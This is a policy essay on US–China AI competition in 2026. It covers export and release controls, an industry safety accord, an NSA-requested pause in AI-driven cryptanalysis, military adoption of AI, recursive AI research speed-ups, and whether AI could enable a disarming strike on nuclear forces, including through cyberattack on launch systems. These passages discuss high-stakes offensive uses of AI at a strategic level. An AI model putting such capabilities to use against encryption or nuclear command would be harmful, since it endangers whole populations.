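The framework exempts open models, probably to help American developers compete with Chinese ones, according to TechCentral.ie. This seems the wrong way round for security, since a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. But an American review could not have stopped Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.3 that same month, and covering open models would mostly slow American developers, whose open models are well behind the Chinese ones. The exemption therefore adds little risk for now, though it would add far more if an American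 company published the weights of a frontier model. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials said in August they were considering extending the framework to open models.

The review seems less voluntary in practice than on paper. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which he does not name. What happened to Anthropic in June also gives companies good reason to take part.

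Civilian testing has meanwhile weakened. CAISI, which produced the government's best public evidence of China's lag, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has had no permanent director for months and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The NSA has far more staff and expertise but publishes much less, so outsiders will find it harder to check official claims about the size of the American lead.

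### The accord and the task force

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Each promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended break-ins, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee both. President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it contains no penalties (Hindustan Times, *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*).

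The same day, he signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents. The order changes no law and has no obvious effect on the spread of models, but it is why the November chip rule refers to "SI" semiconductors.

On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who oversees the NSA, heads the force, and its leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The force told developers to report incidents. Under the deadlines it set for the AI Responsibility Accord, companies are to have their auditors by the end of 2026 and hold the first meetings of their board committees by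 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

The accord may make models less likely to misbehave, but none of its four layers deals with theft, distillation or the release of weights. Michael has defended the approach as a way to earn public trust before Congress writes a law that "could kill the industry", according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*.

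Three bills before Congress in early December would let the Commerce Department block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the three, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast they make their models more capable. But most of it would take effect only after 18 months, several times longer than the current American lead.

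### The NSA and the cryptography findings

A dangerous discovery can be much easier to steal than a model, because a new way to break a code might fit in a few pages, while a model's weights take up an enormous file that is useless without chips. Governments faced this problem in 2026, when AI models became good at the mathematics behind encryption.

In July, Anthropic published early results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its researchers had used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. They reported that neither result affected any system in use, which made publication fairly easy to justify.

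Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress, according to VandeHei. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research*. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. The NSA also urged organisations to switch quickly to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

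OpenAI and Anthropic responded with a joint statement on 5 December. They confirmed that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and it is unclear whether every company stopped work.

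A pause allows time to replace the old encryption, which may take large organisations years. But two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and the best Chinese models are only months behind. Rivals also now know that there are weaknesses to find and that the search is worth their compute. A pause cannot protect messages that a foreign service has already recorded and is keeping until it can read them. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as making them and would gain from being one of the few to know about a weakness. Its public push for better encryption suggests that it put defence first this time.

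### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, though foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The ministry said most AI technology could still be exported freely. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

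The American order against Anthropic cut off foreigners' use of a service but left the weights where they were. The Chinese draft would do nearly the reverse, keeping some weights in China while letting foreigners use the service. This would protect the technology without giving up customers, but it would do nothing to stop distillation.

The draft matters mainly because it would give Beijing a legal way to restrict future releases if Chinese leaders decided openness no longer served them. It could also clash with Chinese companies' plans. SemiAnalysis expects some of them to respond to the American chip rule by training models in China and running them abroad. That could require permission from both governments if the model is restricted.

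### What each tool can stop

| Tool | Effect on a rival's next model | Effect on copies of today's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US chip controls | Slow it, probably by months | Limit how many a rival can run |
| US ban on foreign access to a model | Deprives the rival of outputs to train on | Stops use of the service, but not of stolen or open weights |
| US review before release | Little or none | Delays public access to closed models |
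| White House accord | None | None |
| Pause in cryptography research | None, though it may delay a rival's discoveries | None |
| China's draft controls | Little or none | Could keep weights of future closed models in China |

Of these tools, only chip controls have a large effect on a rival state's next model. They do much less against an armed group, which can rent or buy the few dozen chips it needs to run an open model. Review before release helps most against such a group because it gives hospitals and power companies time to repair their systems, though it stops nothing permanently. Its value depends on how many of these organizations are among the trusted partners.

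No government can recall an open model, and American measures do little about theft. A stolen frontier model would be worth more to China than many thousands of smuggled chips, since China already has enough chips to run one. Yet the new American measures leave the protection of weights mostly to the companies, and the high-security storage in the August framework applies only during the 30-day review.

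## From a good model to military power

The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for their guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield and attack on its own, and they overtook Britain in using carriers to fight. Export controls and better security can protect a lead in AI models, but they can't make an armed force use those models well.

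### Money and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz uses the aircraft carrier to explain his adoption-capacity theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). The theory holds that who benefits from a new way of fighting depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money needed depends on the price of the hardware and on whether civilian customers help pay to develop it. To make the organisational change, an armed force may have to retrain its people, promote different kinds of officers, and give up a task it considers its main purpose.

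Carrier warfare requires both a lot of money and extensive reorganisation. The Soviet Union tried to master it for decades and failed, and by 2018 China's navy had been working on it for about twenty years and was only starting to get good at it. Most countries instead chose to threaten carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz's 2010 book. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required little reorganisation, so they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established group to adopt. Al-Qaeda took it up, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did.

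Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF object that Horowitz used terrorist groups' age to measure their flexibility, when size would have been a better measure. This is a problem for the theory, because it is often hard to tell whether an organisation can change until it has tried.

Horowitz expected some military uses of AI to be much easier to adopt than others. Project Maven's early tools sorted drone video faster without threatening anyone's career. AI that helps run a battle would need new specialists, and the services would have to promote people who understood both combat and algorithms. He pointed out that the US Air Force, dominated by fighter pilots, had hesitated to invest in drones.

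In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) gives an example from his time as an Army aviation officer. In Iraq in 2006, a task force that paired drones with Apache helicopters raised its success rate from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent, according to its commander. From 2014 the Army experimented with putting Apaches and drones under one command, but only as a stopgap for the scout helicopters it was retiring. It chose the ageing Shadow drone and treated it as an extra pair of eyes for the helicopter crew. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war, yet the Army continued the programme until 2025.

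### Inventing first or using widely

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In his 2024 book, which Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries have risen by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. These technologies, such as electricity, keep improving and come to be used in most industries.

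In the late nineteenth century, Germany made breakthroughs in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by spreading machine tools and standard parts through many industries. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and more widely through American businesses, which helped American productivity surge in the 1990s. Ding attributes both American successes largely to education systems that trained many ordinary engineers as well as a few star scientists.

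*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the argument to armed forces, using electricity as its main case. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganised the work around that. Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919, but the full effect on productivity did not come until the 1920s. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Submarines, which had far fewer uses, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913.

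Ding and Dafoe conclude that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, well ahead of most rivals, but its electrical industry was too weak to build on that start. Horowitz had suggested that AI might narrow the gaps between militaries, since companies would spread it around the world, though he also described a scenario in which the gaps didn't narrow. The disagreement matters more for middle powers than for China, which has a strong AI industry.

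Daniel Drezner of Tufts University argues that Ding's theory explains the past but is of little use for policy, because nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until they have spread. He adds that if a shift in power begins decades before anyone sees it, politicians have little reason to act. David Kang of the University of Southern California thinks Japan failed to catch up partly because its population was too small, but more because it turned inward and avoided economic reforms. Ding replies about size that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its whole economy 71 per cent, so the challenge was real. That is a good answer about size, but it doesn't address Kang's other explanation, and a few historical cases are weak evidence for a general law.

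Ding expects the United States to do well at spreading AI. But Stanford's AI Index, as reported by The Cipher Brief, ranked the country 24th in the world for AI adoption in April 2026, at 28 per cent, against 61 per cent for Singapore. The index covers civilian use, and the United States could be far behind Singapore but still ahead of China.

### Why jet engines are harder to copy than models

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) argues that advanced weapons have become much harder to imitate. Before the First World War, Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was still struggling to match American jet fighters, despite spying and easy access to information.

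The reason is partly that modern weapons leave almost no room for error. The Gillis note in The Diplomat's *China’s Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. Much of the knowledge needed to reach that standard is also tacit, meaning engineers learn it through experience and can't fully explain it. The Gillis quote former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors in War on the Rocks: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen". A reply in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that export controls and intellectual-property law also hold imitators back, so complexity may be only part of the explanation.

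The finding does not hold for a frontier model on its own. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips and some standard software to run it, whereas someone who stole the plans for a jet engine would still have to learn how to make it. Rivals that train their own models have also caught up within months.

It holds better for software that has to work inside a weapon. The Gillis count aerospace software engineering among China's weak points. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models perform about 30 per cent worse on the small computers that drones can carry than in the laboratory. A military also needs its own data, and in 2024 the manager of an Army AI project said the service's data was unlabelled and "spread out all over the place". A rival that copied an American model would still have to connect it to sensors, weapons and people, but the United States has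 to do that work too.

### Evidence from recent wars

American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war, or about 340 a day, with help from the Maven Smart System. According to an official Steckler cites, the military could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised this to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. The processing and strike figures may not be fully comparable, but AI seems to have sped up the analysis far more than the strikes, which also need aircraft, munitions and approvals.

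Steckler judges that the faster bombing brought neither strategic success nor a new way of fighting. The case still shows that a frontier model can make a large difference inside an existing system, though the quick gain from Claude followed years of slower work on that system, which the Pentagon had been developing since 2017.

In Ukraine, the most useful battlefield AI has little to do with frontier models. Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, and human pilots still fly most of them. One Ukrainian company sells a $300 guidance module, and such modules can keep a drone on course to its target after jamming cuts off the pilot. A 2025 CSIS report that Steckler cites found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, though the strikes were still imprecise. Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025,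 which suggests it doesn't expect to replace them soon.

Both sides adopt new equipment quickly. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in two weeks. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it", a soldier told Steckler. Ruzic (2026) reports in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that the manufacturer of Russia's Lancet attack drone improves it by responding to operators' complaints within weeks. Russia claims that 77.7 per cent of Lancets hit their targets, though it has an obvious interest in a high figure.

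Ruzic contrasts this with Western defence programmes, which typically take five to ten years. He thinks war and sanctions pushed Russia towards choices that rich militaries avoid, such as accepting more technical failures. Accepting failures makes sense for a drone that costs about $35,000, but it would be a bad way to find the faults in a missile-defence system. Ruzic also accepts that a country at peace could not fully reproduce Ukraine's methods, because they depend on a threat to national survival.

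The American record with drones is mixed. The Biden administration promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but by the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, mostly Switchblades costing about $100,000 each. By contrast, a small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for a cheap attack drone, LUCAS, and American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Commanders may hesitate to adopt even new software. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of a US warship put off installing an AI update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

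Less evidence is available on China. Ruzic thinks it combines Western technology with Russian speed, but he infers this from exercises, official writings and other outside signs. Chinese purchasing records show many small, fast orders and no reorganisation of the force around AI. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have had no comparable test.

### Adoption time and the model lag

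The Cipher Brief calls a lead of three to six months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The argument is mostly right, but it leaves out how long the rival's forces take. Suppose the follower gets an equally good model L months after the leader. If the leader's forces need A₁ months to adopt it and the follower's need A₂, the leader has the new capability in use first by

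F = L + A₂ − A₁ months.

Suppose the follower's models are six months behind the leader's. If both sides need three years to turn a model into military power, the leader finishes six months earlier. If the follower needs only two years, it finishes six months before the leader. A one-year difference in adoption time therefore matters more than the American lead in models, by any recent estimate of that lead.

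A government seeking a decisive advantage usually wants to use a model while its rival has nothing comparable, which requires L to be larger than A₁. The lag in 2026 was about three to seven months. Ukraine waited fifteen months between the American agreement to send F-16s and the arrival of the first jets, and several more months before they made much difference, although the aircraft had existed for decades. The US Navy's Fire Scout unmanned helicopter took seven years from contract to clearance for operations. If a use of AI needs changes on this scale, the rival would have a comparable model before the forces were ready.

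This could change, because a military that reorganises once can use many later models. The Pentagon has shown that it can install a new version of a familiar model within days. If both countries had forces built around AI, each new American model might bring an advantage lasting about as long as the lag between their models. Reorganising may also produce a longer-lasting lead than the models do. A rival can match a model in months, but the Soviet Union never matched American carrier operations.

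### Tasks that can use a short lead

Cyber operations are the clearest case of military work that needs very little reorganisation to use a new model. The people who break into foreign networks already work in specialist units and use software for most of the job, and they can try a new model without a factory or a new doctrine. The NSA was using Mythos within weeks of its announcement. If a unit needs one month to start using a model and the rival is five months behind, the unit has about four months with a tool that the rival lacks.

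Even in cyber operations, though, a better model does not remove every delay. Attackers may still need intelligence about the target and a way into networks that are cut off from the internet. They also need permission, and if the attack supports a military operation, other forces have to be ready at the right moment. Four months may be enough for an operation that planners have already prepared, but not for one they have to start from scratch.

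AI might also speed up its own adoption. Earlier general-purpose technologies spread slowly partly because few people had the skills to apply them, and a model that writes good software supplies some of those skills. It could connect old databases, build training simulations and help a unit adapt a tool without waiting for a contractor. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI may spread differently from earlier technologies because it replaces workers. If it does, the fifteen years the US Navy needed to adopt radio would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

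AI should speed up adoption most where the delay comes from writing code or paperwork. A model can't produce the batteries and motors that American drone makers lack, and it can't make a commander trust a system. In May 2025 the Pentagon reduced the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent, but cutting tests may not save time, because troops may refuse to use systems that nobody has properly tested. Rivals would get the same help from AI a few months later, so they could speed up too.

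Steckler expects a major war to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, but shortages of parts and the difficulty of fitting systems together would remain. During the Second World War, the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production before testing was finished, and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire.

On this evidence, military tasks divide roughly as follows.

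| Task | What has to change | Can forces use a lead of a few months? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding software flaws and attacking networks | Little, since specialist units exist | Yes, especially in operations they have already prepared |
| Translating, analysing intelligence and drafting plans | Little, if staff check the results | Yes |
| Processing targets | Little where a system such as Maven exists, a great deal elsewhere | Partly, because strikes have other limits |
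| Managing a battle across several services | Careers, authority, and links between systems | Probably not |
| Using autonomous drones in large numbers | Factories, training, supply, and control of airspace and radio frequencies | No |
| Replacing crewed aircraft and ships with cheap machines | Budgets, doctrine, and the structure of the force | No |

The tasks at the top of the table also suit frontier models better because the largest models run in data centres, and an enemy will try to cut the connection between a data centre and the front. The Cipher Brief notes that OpenAI's Pentagon contract provides access only through the cloud, so the military can't build those models into weapons. In March 2026 the Army announced a project to develop AI that works with poor communications, but it is at an early stage. For now, small drones have to rely on much smaller models, and a country that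 leads in frontier models may have no advantage in those.

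## Whether a lead could be decisive

Armed forces usually need longer to absorb a new technology than rivals need to copy an AI model. Some people think AI could still decide the contest between great powers, because it could do the work of millions of engineers and speed up its own development. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this forcefully in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

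Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition, whose technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi soldiers died and Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead, and that a few months might suffice if AI improves fast enough.

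### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, wanted the government to act on this kind of argument. In November 2024, its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give their supplies a DX rating, its highest priority, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders first.

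The commission argued that a country leading in key technologies would tip the balance of power, particularly where moving first brings an advantage. But it also judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total compute and models, and that China was having mixed success. A country in that position needs a crash programme only if it thinks that AGI would end the contest or that its lead is about to disappear. The original Manhattan Project also had a clearer goal. Its scientists would know when they had an atomic bomb, while experts still disagree about what would count as AGI.

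A year later, President Trump used the same comparison for a different purpose. His order creating the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025) called for an effort to apply AI to science "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

By the summer of 2026, American officials were using nuclear language about existing models. On 30 June the CIA's director told a technology conference that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* interpreted this as a tacit defence of the administration's restrictions on new models, which had taken Anthropic's best ones offline that month. A recently departed senior official made a similar comparison in *U.S. military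 wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Government testers were testing whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, and he said that stopping its use would have been "unilateral disarmament". Both remarks show how highly officials rate the models as cyber weapons, but neither man claimed that a lead in them would be decisive.

### One model, a million workers

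A country needs about twenty years to raise and educate a programmer, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes. When training ends, the chips used for it can run copies of the model. This is the idea behind the million programmers in Mitre's question to senators.

The number of copies of a model that a company or country can run depends on how many chips it has. Suppose 40 chips can hold a large model and run 100 agents at once. A company with 100,000 chips could run 250,000 agents, and a rival with the same model and a fifth of the chips could run 50,000. The United States has roughly five times as much high-end compute as China, so it would keep an advantage of about this size even if China stole its best model. The argument from copies is therefore stronger in one way than the argument from a lead in time, because the advantage doesn't end when the rival's model catches up.

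But a million copies of one model are less useful than a million different people, because they tend to make the same mistakes, and if one can't solve a problem, the others may not be able to either. They help most with work that can be split into separate pieces, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws, and much less when each step depends on the last or requires something physical, such as a sea trial. The rival can also use its 50,000 agents to repair its own software.

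### Faster research and a wider gap

The argument that a lead could be decisive depends most on feedback. If AI does much of AI research, a better model helps its owner build the next one sooner, and a small lead could become a large one.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a forecast. A leader is six months ahead of a follower, and both improve at the ordinary pace of one month of progress per month. The leader then crosses a threshold at which its AI triples the pace of research. Over the next six months, it makes 18 months of ordinary progress. The follower makes six, which brings it to the threshold. From then on both advance at triple speed, so the gap stays at 18 months of ordinary progress. Yet the follower still reaches every level six months after the leader, so a lag measured in months would show no change at all. In general,

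gap = S × L,

where L is the lag in months when the follower crosses the threshold and S is how many times faster than usual research goes.

Copying shrinks L. Suppose the follower steals the model that crossed the threshold two months after the crossing, and has the chips to run it. By then the leader has made six months' worth of progress at the ordinary pace, so the gap is six months instead of 18. Stealing this model would hurt the leader much more than stealing today's models, because the thief would also gain the faster research it makes possible. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the danger, and wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could get in easily.

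A limit on chips shrinks S. Researchers have to test ideas by training models, and AI that thinks faster doesn't make those training runs shorter. If AI makes a share f of research s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

If AI triples the speed of half the work but the other half still has to wait for chips, research as a whole goes only 1.5 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would go only twice as fast.

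Feedback could also continue past a single threshold. Suppose the leader's pace triples again, to nine times the original speed, once it has made 18 months of ordinary progress. The follower reaches that point six months later, and by then the leader has made another 54 months of ordinary progress.

| Illustration | Lag | Gap in ordinary progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research triples in speed | 6 months | 18 months |
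| Same, but half the work waits for chips | 6 months | 9 months |
| Follower steals the threshold model after 2 months | 2 months | 6 months |
| Theft and the chip limit together | 2 months | 3 months |
| Speed triples a second time | 6 months | 54 months |

Even 54 months is much less than the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. Research would have to go 40 times faster than usual to turn a six-month lag into 20 years of progress. The leader would also still have to turn that progress in AI into weapons.

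Aschenbrenner's answer on weapons is that robots will build factories that build more robots, and he expects the economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. That would be extraordinary, but an economy growing at 30 per cent a year still takes more than two and a half years to double. His scenario in which a lead of only months is enough therefore has to rely on capabilities the leader could use almost at once, such as superhuman hacking, small drone swarms and new biological weapons.

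Whether feedback keeps accelerating research depends on what economists of AI call r, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Once AI does the research, each doubling comes sooner than the last if r is above 1, while progress slows again without more people or chips if r is below 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that r must eventually fall below 1 because computing has physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

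### How much AI speeds up AI research today

OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it aims to build an automated AI researcher. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Both have a stake in the idea, but AI is doing more of the work of AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research compute spent on running coding models grew a hundredfold in six months.

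The effect on the speed of research is harder to measure. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which is probably too high. According to METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, the company put the speed-up in its overall research at "well short of" double. Both figures could be roughly right, because research also depends on compute. METR's analyst guessed that overall progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as productive, and that this could happen within a year or so.

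That guess fits the formula above if AI can speed up 70 per cent of the work. But on the same assumption, researchers would have to become 21 times as productive to triple the speed of research. The formula is crude, since faster researchers may also find ways to use fewer chips. Still, it shows that individual researchers can report large gains while the company as a whole speeds up only modestly.

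Evidence from software engineering supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public. It used language models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8 per cent of the days they worked in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have chosen to build less.

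Results are a better test than effort, and they are mixed. The length of task that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. But developers were also using far more compute, so AI's contribution is hard to isolate. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concluded that gains in researchers' productivity were probably too small to explain the jump to Mythos Preview. One of 18 researchers in an internal survey thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist. In August 2026, METR found no clear acceleration in the public record of improvements to algorithms and called this "somewhat of a puzzle", given how many successes had been announced. Reports of AI improving algorithms are biased towards successes, which may explain part of the puzzle. Companies may also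 be keeping their best methods secret.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most useful data, such as companies' records of who or what wrote their code, is private. It adds that companies may need more automation just to keep up the current pace, as further improvements become harder to find. In 2025, forecasters estimated an 8 to 20 per cent chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the estimate was 18 per cent if AI systems came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

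On this evidence, S was above 1 in 2026 but probably below 2, so a six-month lead was worth less than a year of ordinary progress. Most of these figures are based on models weaker than those of late 2026, so planners should treat a tripling as possible within a few years but should not assume that it has begun.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

A nuclear-armed rival can threaten to destroy the leader's cities however far it falls behind in AI. To be fully decisive, a lead has to remove that threat.

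Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors and analysis might find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip into the rival's territory and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived.

A cyberattack would be faster because it needs no factories. But the strike in Mitre's "wonder weapon" example would prevent only cyber retaliation, so a submarine could still launch its missiles. To disarm a nuclear power with software, an attacker would have to get into the system that carries launch orders, or into the weapons themselves, and prevent a launch until it had destroyed the weapons.

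### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, answers this case in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Before nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, he argues, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the country with more people, money and tanks usually won. A nuclear state can destroy cities even while losing on the battlefield. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of America's population, but the United States can't safely invade it, and that would still be true if AGI made the American economy ten times larger.

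Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side can throw the weaker one regardless of which cares more. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

AGI would therefore have to enable either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. In a first strike, the attacker has to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of people and machines have to perform correctly, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. An AI system could simulate the strike, but only a real attack would test the simulation's assumptions. If they were wrong, the leader who ordered the strike could lose the country's cities to retaliation.

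If a rival has 200 weapons and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. A 98 per cent chance overall requires 99.99 per cent reliability against each weapon. A cyberattack might instead disable every weapon at once by exploiting a single flaw, but it could also fail against all of them if the rival had repaired that flaw without the attacker knowing.

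The defender would also adapt. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, issue launch codes on paper and build decoys. It could decide where to move its launchers by flipping coins, which no intelligence can predict without physical access. If the oceans became transparent, nuclear submarines could hide in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines can't follow. Fearon thinks the effects of a successful cyberattack on the command system would be temporary, so the attacker would still need to follow it with bombs or a change of government.

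He is even more doubtful about a perfect defence, because missiles can change course unpredictably and travel among decoys. Even if defences stopped every missile, a country could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, or send them into ports on underwater drones. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

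Fearon admits that someone can always imagine an AGI that defeats each of these measures, perhaps by controlling the minds of the people who run the weapons. But he argues that if AGI could do anything, there would be no point in racing for it, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He therefore sees little reason to panic about a rival getting AGI first, and worries more about terrorists with biological weapons.

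### The best answer to Fearon

Fearon's argument is more convincing about where a long competition would end than about the months or years before the defender has adapted, and he concedes that time lags matter. A country can build decoys fairly quickly but needs many years to build new submarines. If AI made it possible to locate submarines with sensors already in the water, the defender's weapons might be unusually exposed for a time. This would be most dangerous for a country with a small arsenal and few ways of hiding it. Russia, with its large and varied forces, would have more time to adapt.

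An attacker could also test more of a strike than Fearon suggests. It could follow a rival's submarines for a year in peacetime and check its predictions against when they return to port. It could quietly enter a command network and see whether it keeps its access through several software updates. It couldn't test the final, simultaneous attack or the enemy's response, but a leader might no longer feel that the whole plan depended on a computer's predictions.

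The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and deploy the weapons for such an attack. If AI sped up production as much as design, the defender would have less time to respond. But a force of millions of drones needs factories, materials and workers, which satellites and spies have a good chance of noticing. An attack through software, where recent models have improved fastest, is the most likely to give little warning. In August 2026 the Trump administration told AI companies that it would check in its reviews whether new models could break into the networks that control nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research and advocacy group, puts new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces first among the risks it lists (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025).

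A lead might bring large gains without disarming a rival. Nuclear threats are believable when a country's survival is at stake, but much less so over an island or a border region. Fearon accepts that the first country to use AGI well in battle might take or hold such territory. His example is better targeting that helps China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. American planners would care a great deal about that, but it would fall far short of letting one country impose its will on the other.

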